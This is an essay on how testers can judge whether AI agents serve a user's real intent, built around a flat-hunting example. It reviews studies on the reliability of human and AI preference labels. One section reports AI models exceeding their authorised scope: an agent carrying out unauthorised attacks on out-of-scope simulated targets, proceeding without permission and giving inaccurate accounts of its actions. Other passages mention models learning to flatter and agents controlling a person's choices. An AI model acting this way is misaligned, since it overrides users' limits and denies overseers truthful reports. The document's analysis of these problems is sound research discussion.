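The woman's statement can be faulty in different ways, and the same score can mean different things depending on the fault. If she says the commute matters most when size actually does, her criteria let in small flats near the office and rule out large ones farther away. The formulas describe this kind of fault well, but the score may not reveal it at first. If the flats near the office are all large, rules based on commute and size pick the same ones. Every verdict would then be right even though her weights were wrong, and errors would appear only when the agent started searching another part of the city. To find such a fault early, a tester needs listings that include small flats near the office and large ones farther away.

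When she leaves out a criterion, the ones she states can let in flats she does not want, but the omission never rules out a flat she does want. Suppose 30 of the 100 listings meet her stated criteria, but she would reject six of them because the building has no lift, and she forgot to mention that she wants one. An agent that has learned about the lift would send her the other 24 and score 94% across all the listings. If the tester checks only the flats the agent sent, that agent scores 100%, but so does an agent that sends all 30. Comparing weights can be worse still if the tester enters a zero for everything she did not mention, because that marks down the agent that has learned about the lift. Recording those weights as unknown avoids the penalty but does not reward the agent.

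If she has not made up her mind about a flat, there is no right answer for that listing, so true agreement and the error rate are undefined for it. The tester can still compute a score. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged whether AI agents had complied with a written policy, and at first they agreed on only 65% of cases. Agreement later rose to 74%, but largely because both answered "compliant" more often, which makes agreement by chance more likely. The researchers then settled every disputed case, so every case has a final label. Many of the disputed cases probably had a right answer that one person had missed. Any that did not can't be identified from the final labels alone, though the researchers also published the original ones.

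Suppose the woman is undecided about 20 of the 100 listings. The agent matches her criteria on 76 of the 80 she has decided about and on 10 of the other 20, so it scores 86% overall. But the ten mismatches among the undecided listings are not mistakes by her or the agent, because those listings have no right answer. On the 80 that do, the agent scores 95%.

Hui and Walter's method would not expose the problem. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) write in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* that models of this type define the true status statistically. Such a model would estimate how many flats she wants even if she had not decided.

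The tester therefore has to find the listings the person is undecided about before scoring anything. Asking in different forms can help, as it did with the bets that many people ranked one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. A random slip can also change an answer, so the tester should look for answers that change consistently with the form of the question. This method will not reveal a person's false belief about herself if the belief leads her to the same answer in every form.

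## Evidence from people who rate AI answers

AI companies pay annotators to compare or rate AI answers on a large scale, and use the results to train and test models. The annotators' choices serve as the reference for what people want. Researchers have recently tested how reliable these choices are by secretly swapping them and by asking annotators the same question twice.

### How comparisons become a score

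In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a request and two possible answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score and so predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the AI to produce answers that score highly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual formula:

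probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, both choices are equally likely. If answer A scores 1 point higher, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to better fit the annotators' recorded choices, which developers call labels.

The formula allows people to be inconsistent, but treats this as random variation around a fixed difference between the answers. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), developers also assume that they would get the same scores whichever annotators they hired and however they worded the question, and therefore that one judgement per pair is enough.

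Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions behind RLHF: each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and combining many annotators' choices recovers what they really think. Other researchers had already challenged the third, because people may disagree over values and not just by mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two.

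### Swapping the chosen answer

Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to pick the better of two AI answers to each of 20 requests. The requests and answers came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After 10 of the choices, participants had to write why they preferred the answer they had picked. In four of those 10 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

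Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, compared with 87% in the original experiment with faces. Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% | Praised details that appeared only in that answer |
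| Described the answer on the page | 21% | Praised a list of steps that appeared only in that answer |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But of the justifications that clearly described one of the answers, 62% described the one the participant had actually chosen.

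AI models first sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the results by hand. A justification counted as noticing the swap only if the participant explicitly said that the answer was the wrong one. Complaints about its quality did not count. Nine participants described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards without having objected to any of their four swaps, so some must have noticed and kept quiet. Wu argues that this makes no difference to developers, since annotation platforms record only the choice.

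However, as in the experiment with faces, participants chose before the swap. The recorded label was still the answer they had picked, so an unnoticed swap does not show that the label was wrong.

The experiment suggests that annotators would be bad at catching mistakes in the records. Wu gives a real example, a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that nobody found until months after the dataset was released. Correcting the ratings changed which answer was preferred in nearly half of the examples.

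Accepting a swapped answer could also change what an annotator chooses next, as it did in the experiments with faces and political opinions. Wu did not test this, and ordinary annotation involves no swaps. Professional platforms often keep both answers on screen, which should make a mix-up easier to spot. The study has a single author, 50 participants and one dataset, so the exact rate may not carry over to other settings.

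In the same experiment, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when chance would give about 50%. The original annotators and researchers had agreed on about 63%. Many of these pairs must therefore be close calls or matters of taste, and two people can disagree on them without either being wrong about which answer they prefer.

### Fifteen AI judges

Developers sometimes use AI models instead of human annotators, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

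Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. A model can catch the error by rereading its earlier reply, so Wu repeated the test using earlier replies that gave only the choice, with no explanation. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement.

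Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the models what they had chosen, but added that the other answer was much better and they should reconsider. The typical model then switched 91.4% of the time. This is worrying for anyone who discusses a verdict with an AI judge, but developers can avoid the problem by recording the first verdict and never arguing with it. Most of the fifteen models were also smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026.

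### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu also tested how much damage wrong labels would do by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion.

Wu measured the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers on 8,552 other pairs. Flipping about 16% of labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and flipping about 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the reward model favoured the same answer as the annotator, barely changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

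A reward model can still rank two answers correctly when the gap between their scores shrinks. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. The scoring formula then gives A a lead of 1.39 points. If someone flips 22% of the labels at random, 66.8% of the labels will favour A (0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.22), and A will still be ahead, but by only 0.70 points.

Wu's other measurements are better evidence of harm. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, and with 30% flipped, it ranked about 20% differently. Much of this change did not show up in accuracy because some of the new rankings happened to match the annotators' choices. The scores also depended more on answer length.

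Wu also generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests and had the flawed reward models pick the best. As scored by the reward model trained on the original labels, the picks got worse as Wu flipped more labels. With half the labels flipped, picking by score was no better than picking at random, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. But the flawed model's own scores for its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from.

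Flipping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly eliminated the signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Wu considers this important because people are most easily misled about close comparisons.

These results don't show how many labels are wrong in practice. The 91% is the share of swaps that participants failed to report, and the flipped labels are errors that Wu added at random. Real errors may be rarer, but they may also follow a pattern, which would make them harder to average out.

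Wu estimates that the dataset already had 10% to 15% noise, which may be too low. If two people shared the same preferences and made independent mistakes, each would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time for them to agree on only 63% of pairs. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in taste, so the true error rate is probably lower than a quarter.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

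Ghafouri and colleagues examine the labels more directly by looking for annotators who contradict themselves. They sort ratings into four types, using examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people around the world rated AI answers on a 100-point scale.

| Type of rating | One annotator's ratings of the same answer | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Leave it out or give it less weight |
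| Constructed preference: the person puts a judgement together on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the answer or the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, which may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Use it for training |

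They propose four ways to tell the types apart:

- Ask about the same item at different times.
- Ask about the same thing in different words.
- Show the two answers in the opposite order.
- Compare ratings of different items that involve the same value.

These checks would not reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, since each could still rate answers consistently.

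In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer to the same request twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. The sorting also relied on judgement. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but that nearly follows from their criterion, which was whether they could imagine a reason to prefer one rating over another.

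Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. This probably overestimates how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 conflicting pairs the researchers examined more closely, only 65 involved the same answer. In the others, the annotator had rated different answers, which may have deserved different scores.

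### The same request in different words

The evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent.

| Subject of both requests | Ratings within 15 points | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average rating of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 89% | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
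| Finding security flaws in an app | 63% | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 58% | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

For the app, many people rated the two versions very differently, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were almost the same. For the reactor, people tended to rate one version as more harmful, so averaging did not remove the difference. One person rated the two versions 100 and 0. The two requests may not have been quite equivalent, since a single researcher decided which pairs were. Three pairs are also too few to tell how often wording shifts an average.

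### Removing inconsistent annotators

Developers mostly use combined ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether leaving out inconsistent annotators changes the result. For each person, they divided the variation in PluriHarms ratings within a topic, such as privacy, by the variation in randomly chosen ratings, and counted people with a high ratio as inconsistent.

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts average harm ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The detailed results support a smaller shift in ratings. The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half, who gave lower harm ratings. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

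The researchers found the flipped verdicts by repeatedly drawing panels of five annotators and recording the majority's view. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. Some verdicts are therefore so close that drawing the panel from either half can change them.

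The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because requests about privacy differ in how harmful they are and a careful annotator should rate them differently. Someone who rates them all 100 would look more consistent. The measure does not show whether a person would rate the same request the same way twice. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

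One objection Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that the inconsistent annotators weren't paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on wording and content. Age, politics, education and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen such people out in advance.

Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that a better statistical model could account for the noise. They argue that one noise model should not treat non-attitudes and constructed preferences alike, because only constructed preferences carry any information. The distinction is sound, but it is useful only if developers can tell the two apart, and the researchers concede that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look identical. They also accept that nobody yet knows how much these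 problems affect finished AI models.

### Judging the same pair again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. In each pair, the AI had used stored information about the person to write only one of the answers. Because these people were judging help meant for them, they were much more like principals than Wu's participants were.

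Ten of these people judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". That difference is plausible but could be chance, since there were 46 comparisons in the first group and 29 in the second.

People can have real preferences and still repeat their choices only 68% of the time. Someone who has an 80% chance of picking their favoured answer each time will pick the same answer twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). In the scoring formula, an 80% chance corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points for the favoured answer. Some of the other 32% of choices may also have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

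The reward model, trained and tested only on the "much better" judgements, predicted 72.8% of them correctly. If people repeat such judgements 74% of the time, then by the same arithmetic even a program that knew each person's favourite would get only about 85% right. An AI judge with the same personal information as the reward model got 59.6% right. AI judges also favoured the personalised answers substantially more often than the participants did.

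People may answer more consistently when the question isn't about what they like. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. On 24 repeats, they gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. Every other rating was within one point of the original.

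Comparing how often people agree with themselves and with each other on the same items would show how much of their disagreement comes from differences in taste. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) cites earlier studies in which different annotators agreed on 73% to 77% of text summaries but only 60% of pieces of music. If annotators agreed with themselves only 60% of the time on the same music, taste would explain little of the disagreement. These figures come from different studies and tasks, so they cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from taste.

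### What people ask for in their own words

The PRISM survey also asked participants to write two to five sentences telling an AI how it should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 replies from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of them. No other value reached 25%.

People who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Many asked for facts. Others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, or to get reliable sources and expert consensus. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. An answer that sticks to expert consensus could therefore please one person and disappoint another, though both had asked for the truth.

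On some matters, people wanted opposite things. Of the 229 who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65% favoured them and 23% opposed them. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot satisfy both sides.

Many people also added conditions, such as that an AI should never sound human unless asked to. An annotator who picks one of two answers cannot express such conditions.

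To compare these statements with behaviour, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. People who ask for truth may still want it when they pick a false answer, because they may not know it is false. An annotator's choice can show only which answer seemed true to them. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics caught the AI making things up, while another dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

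The written statements averaged 40 words, and people probably mentioned whatever was on their minds and left out what they took for granted. Two human coders independently read a sample and agreed only moderately on which values the statements expressed (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some percentages might change with other coders.

### Where ratings are reliable

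Ghafouri and colleagues expect ratings to work well when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, already have stable views, and do a task that doesn't push them towards an answer. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. The ratings of the Goldman Sachs requests, which almost everyone considered harmless, fit this description. Even in PluriHarms as a whole, most annotators' ratings varied less within a topic than randomly chosen ratings did, so they were not just noise.

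Averages over many people can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing advertisements in AI answers, then repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and calculated overall preferences from each half. Agreement between the halves was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer could therefore expect similar people doing the same task to give nearly the same average. But if the wording of the task influenced everyone in the same way, both halves would contain the same error.

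Annotators' behaviour can also help identify doubtful ratings. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the answers they were comparing. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers at least twice. A developer could use these signs, or ask annotators how strong their preferences are, to find close calls and collect more judgements on them.

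Repeating questions is also fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that in a task with 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that people don't just remember their answer.

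## Whether a stated intent can be the standard

Random slips by annotators can cancel out over thousands of labels, but the flat-hunting agent has only one principal, and its tester needs a standard to score it against. The tester could use the woman's request as she stated it. The tester could also treat her words as evidence of an intention that nobody else can see, and weigh them with her choices. A third option is to wait until she has thought her request over with better information. Some researchers think there is nothing definite to compare the agent with, and that a tester can only offer an estimate.

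### Holding her to what she asked for

A shop that delivers the grey sofa a customer ordered has filled her order correctly, even if she was hoping for blue. A tester can likewise stipulate that a user's request is the standard for an AI agent. An instruction doesn't describe the user's state of mind, so it can't be false, and the agent is given the standard before it acts.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that intent people state directly is a more reliable standard than intent an AI infers. A rule that an agent may read only the files in one folder gives the same result every time, whereas an AI judge has to guess whether opening a password file is "relevant" to repairing a web app.

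Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products available in April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, 15 asked users to approve actions, and 14 let users write rules. None had an AI check each action against the intent it inferred from the user's request. They take this as evidence that human participation works better, but companies may also have chosen these methods because they are cheaper or leave the user responsible.

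Their own analysis also shows weaknesses in this approach. Requests like "fix this bug" leave most decisions open, and an instruction to read a file and do what it says can give authority to whoever wrote the file.

Suppose the woman asks for five flats by Friday, all within half an hour of her office. The agent sends five that meet the limit, but all are on the fourth floor of buildings without a lift. It scores 100% against her request. That may be fair to the company that sells the agent if she forgot to say she needed a lift. But the tester wants to know about intent alignment, which means whether the agent is trying to do what she wants. The score doesn't show this, because an agent that had read her emails about her bad knee and ignored them would get the same score as one that had no way of knowing.

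*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a worse case, also about renting. A user allows an assistant to pay a holding deposit, which is lost if the application fails, and to share only the required documents. After the assistant pays, the letting agency's own AI agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects the violation and stops everything. The user loses the deposit even though the system obeyed every rule. A person could have argued with the agency, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

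We learn more when the agent breaks a request than when it meets one. If the woman set a limit of half an hour and the agent sent her a listing for a flat fifty minutes away without comment, it did something she had ruled out, whatever her reasons for the limit.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its authorised scope

AI companies already test models against limits of this kind. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's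 permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Both reports draw on an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, and neither states how often these failures happened.

OpenAI has published much more about GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did.

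The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a less reassuring result. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of the institute's runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, it attacked targets after the testers had said that anything not listed was out of scope. In others, it noted in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

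The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards and warned that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised a simulation. Both results can be right because the tests used different tasks. OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The research on self-knowledge does not weaken these findings, because the testers checked the model against limits that someone had set beforehand, and nobody had to know why a user might want them. The testers did have to decide whether an agent may do anything that its instructions don't mention, since "nobody forbade it" is an excuse only if it may. The woman may never think to tell her agent not to send her payslips to a landlord, but a default rule that it must ask before sharing documents would protect her anyway.

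However, an agent that did nothing would never exceed its authority. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. A tester therefore needs a second score for how well the agent did the job, and the woman's written limits are not enough to determine that score.

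### Evidence about a hidden intention

Researchers who treat a person's words as evidence often use a model called an assistance game. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 under another name, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed it. The game works like this:

1. The game draws a goal at random from a range of possible goals.
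2. The person knows the goal. The assistant knows only the range and how likely each goal is.
3. Both players act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the hidden goal.
4. The assistant watches what the person does, revises its estimate of the goal and acts on the new estimate.

The assistant does better by finding out what the person wants, so it has a reason to ask questions and to be careful when it is unsure. The person also has a reason to act in ways that teach the assistant. The standard here is the person's hidden goal, and their words and choices are clues to it.

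Invented figures can show how a tester might combine the clues about the woman. The tester starts by thinking the commute and size equally likely to drive her choices. Suppose 80% of people who choose by commute would say the commute matters most, and 40% of people who choose by size would say the same, because everyone expects that answer from someone moving for work. After hearing her statement, the tester should think the commute twice as likely as size.

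Suppose also that people who choose by size save the larger and more distant of two flats 70% of the time, and people who choose by commute do so 30% of the time. The woman has saved the larger flat in four of five comparisons. These choices favour size by (0.7 / 0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1. Combining them with her statement gives odds of about 6.4 to 1, so the tester should be about 86% confident that size drives her choices.

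That calculation treats the five comparisons as independent. If one letting agency had taken flattering photographs of all the large flats, the five choices might provide no more evidence than one, and the tester's confidence would fall to about 54%. The tester also had to choose every percentage. Research on other people can suggest reasonable values, but nothing the woman has said or done provides them.

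A more basic limitation of the model is that the person in it knows the goal from the start. The woman probably knows she wants to move, but she may never have decided how much extra rent she would pay to save ten minutes of travel. An assistant that plays this game with her will still settle on a figure and treat it as something she knew all along.

Assistance games are also hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* reports that earlier work mostly used small grid worlds with at most about ten possible goal settings, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly. Its method guarantees that, over time, they will do at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) as well as the best pair of strategies chosen in hindsight. No efficient method can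 guarantee more if a mathematical conjecture that most computer scientists accept is true. These are worst-case guarantees, and real pairs may do much better.

### Why choices cannot replace her words

If the woman's words are such uncertain evidence, the tester may be tempted to ignore them and look only at what she does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this cannot work by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two components:

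- The reward function, R, says how much the person values each action in each situation.
- The planner, p, turns that reward function into behaviour. It contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality.

The planner, p, maps the reward function, R, to the person's complete behaviour, π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define an opposite planner, −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R). If the opposite planner receives the opposite reward function, the two minus signs cancel:

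(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A rational person with one goal therefore behaves exactly like an anti-rational person with the opposite goal. The table gives four explanations for why the woman saves the larger of two flats whenever their rents are equal.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Space | She picks the flat that suits her best |
| As little space as possible | She picks the flat that suits her worst |
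| Nothing | She saves the larger flat whatever her goals are |
| To do whatever she happens to do at each moment | She always takes the most rewarding action |

Watching her for longer would not help, because all four explanations make the same predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict what the person would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Adding two minus signs takes very little code, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. The last two explanations in the table are simpler still, because they need little more than a description of what she does.

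A realistic explanation is longer because it has to include her biases. If an irrelevant number affects how much she will pay, the explanation must include the size of the effect, and perhaps why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about opposites for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are more complex.

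Nobody would seriously suggest that the woman always picks the flat that suits her worst. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and ask how people know this. People often reach the same conclusions about one another's aims, so they must share assumptions about what people want and how sensibly they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. An observer needs these assumptions to learn anything about goals from choices, and cannot get them from the choices themselves.

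The assumptions matter most when a person is only partly irrational. The woman may save large flats because she wants space, or because she looks through listings late at night, falls for big living rooms and regrets it in the morning. Her saved listings would be the same either way, but a helpful agent would send her large flats in the first case and help her resist them in the second.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and matches his bet. She may want to win money and think, from the odds, that his hand is weaker. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and think from his confident betting that his hand is stronger. These goals are opposites in this hand, but the same bet fits both. Someone who could see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's manner could tell which goal she had.

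A tester cannot look inside the woman's head in this way, but can ask her whether she wants help to stop saving large flats. Testers often get the assumption they need from an answer like this. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting a person's own assessment, because it can vary with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always acted against her own goals might also say the opposite of what she meant. The tester can therefore rely on her answer only if he or she already assumes that she is sincere and at least roughly right about what she prefers.

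That assumption is modest, and the study of homes and films fits it well. But the correlation of about 0.80 between stated and inferred weights for homes depends on Morris and colleagues' assumption that people tend to choose what they value. Under the opposite assumption, every inferred weight would change sign and the correlation would be about −0.80. The result therefore supports the joint assumption that people mostly pursue what they want and mostly know what it is, but not either part alone.

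### What she would say if she knew more

The woman's words might count only after she has corrected them. For example, she says she wants to live near the station but does not know that the line will close for a year. Großmann lists five things that the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) says an AI could be aligned with. These can differ even in a search for a flat.

| Target | What the agent would aim for |
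|---|---|
| Instructions | Five flats within half an hour of the office by Friday |
| Intentions | Five flats she could actually take, including a lift if she needs one |
| Preferences | Flats like those she saves, or those she would save if she knew the facts |
| Interests | A flat where she will sleep well and not run out of money |
| Values | A search that does not mislead landlords or break the law |

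The row for preferences has two versions because Gabriel separates the preferences people show in their behaviour from those they would have if they were informed and rational.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, make a strong argument for a corrected standard. People say they want an AI to be accurate and honest, but when they rate its answers, they tend to reward those that agree with them or sound confident. A model trained on these ratings learns to flatter. Kazeev and Phan conclude that developers should not train AI to match people's combined preferences, but should make competence the objective, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They say these limits express what people want from an AI when they think about it.

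Their proposal would settle some questions in the flat search. The agent may not tell the woman that a journey takes 25 minutes when it takes 45, even if she would enjoy the listing more. It also may not falsely tell her that a large flat has gone in order to save her from a long commute she would regret. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI trained only to produce good outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies, so they make honesty a fixed limit that good outcomes cannot outweigh.

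But Kazeev and Phan leave trade-offs like the one between commute and size to the user, and her statement still conflicts with her choices.

She could try to settle the conflict by thinking harder, but her conclusion might depend on how she went about it, as the students' choice of posters did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds. Arguing for the other answer might have persuaded a different group.

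Correcting a factual mistake is safer because nobody has to guess at the woman's ideal self. If the tester tells her that the railway line will close, she can say whether she still wants to live near the station. Kazeev and Phan discuss a similar method, which asks people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They consider it only a partial improvement, because the answer can still reflect what people already believe.

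The danger is greatest when the agent makes the correction itself. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person chooses imperfectly, an agent that pursues only what it takes to be that person's goal can gain by taking control of their choices. The flat agent could do this just by hiding every large flat. A tester can guard against this by counting a correction only if the woman accepts it after the agent tells her about it. Her acceptance would be another self-report, but a better-informed one.

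### An estimate with nothing to check it against

Bhatia and Neuman reject the search for a true answer. They say that checking an agent's action involves two questions. The first is whether the action followed the rules, for example by staying under budget, which a system can predict beforehand and confirm afterwards. The second is whether the action did what the user wanted. They argue that a prediction about this can't be confirmed, because nobody has formally defined intent and nobody can observe the user's mind.

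Bhatia and Neuman argue that feedback does not verify a user's intent, because a user who accepts a result may only be tolerating it, and people judge a decision more favorably when it turns out well. They therefore want systems to stop describing intent as "verified". Instead, a system should report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate score, labeled as uncertain, for how well the action fits the user's intent. Actions that are harder to undo should need a higher score.

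For the woman, this would work well. The agent would report that all five flats are within half an hour of her office and that it is about 70% confident she will want to view them. That is enough confidence to send her a list, but the agent would ask her before paying a deposit she can't get back.

Großmann reaches a similar conclusion by separating three problems that the phrase "human intentions" can hide: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want, and keeping up when the target changes. The woman's case includes all three. The tester has to choose between her request and her wellbeing, then find out what she wants, and her wishes may change as she looks at flats the agent has selected. Großmann accepts that developers can meet a narrow target if someone specifies it in advance.

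It is hard for Bhatia and Neuman to say what the 70% means. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is good if it rains on about 70% of the days with that forecast. If nothing could show that the intent score was right or wrong, an agent that always reported 70% would be no worse than a careful one. Bhatia and Neuman accept that designers cannot properly tune the threshold for acting, but they defend the score because it shows users the uncertainty that the word "verified" hides. However, users could trust the score even if it were meaningless.

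Their argument also treats two different situations as the same. If the woman has decided not to live on a main road, there is a fact about what she wants, even though nobody else can observe it, and "only an estimate" is the right description. Doctors can't directly observe some infections either, but they can still estimate how often a test is wrong by comparing it with other tests. If the woman has never thought about main roads, there is no such fact yet, so the agent has nothing to estimate and should ask her to decide.

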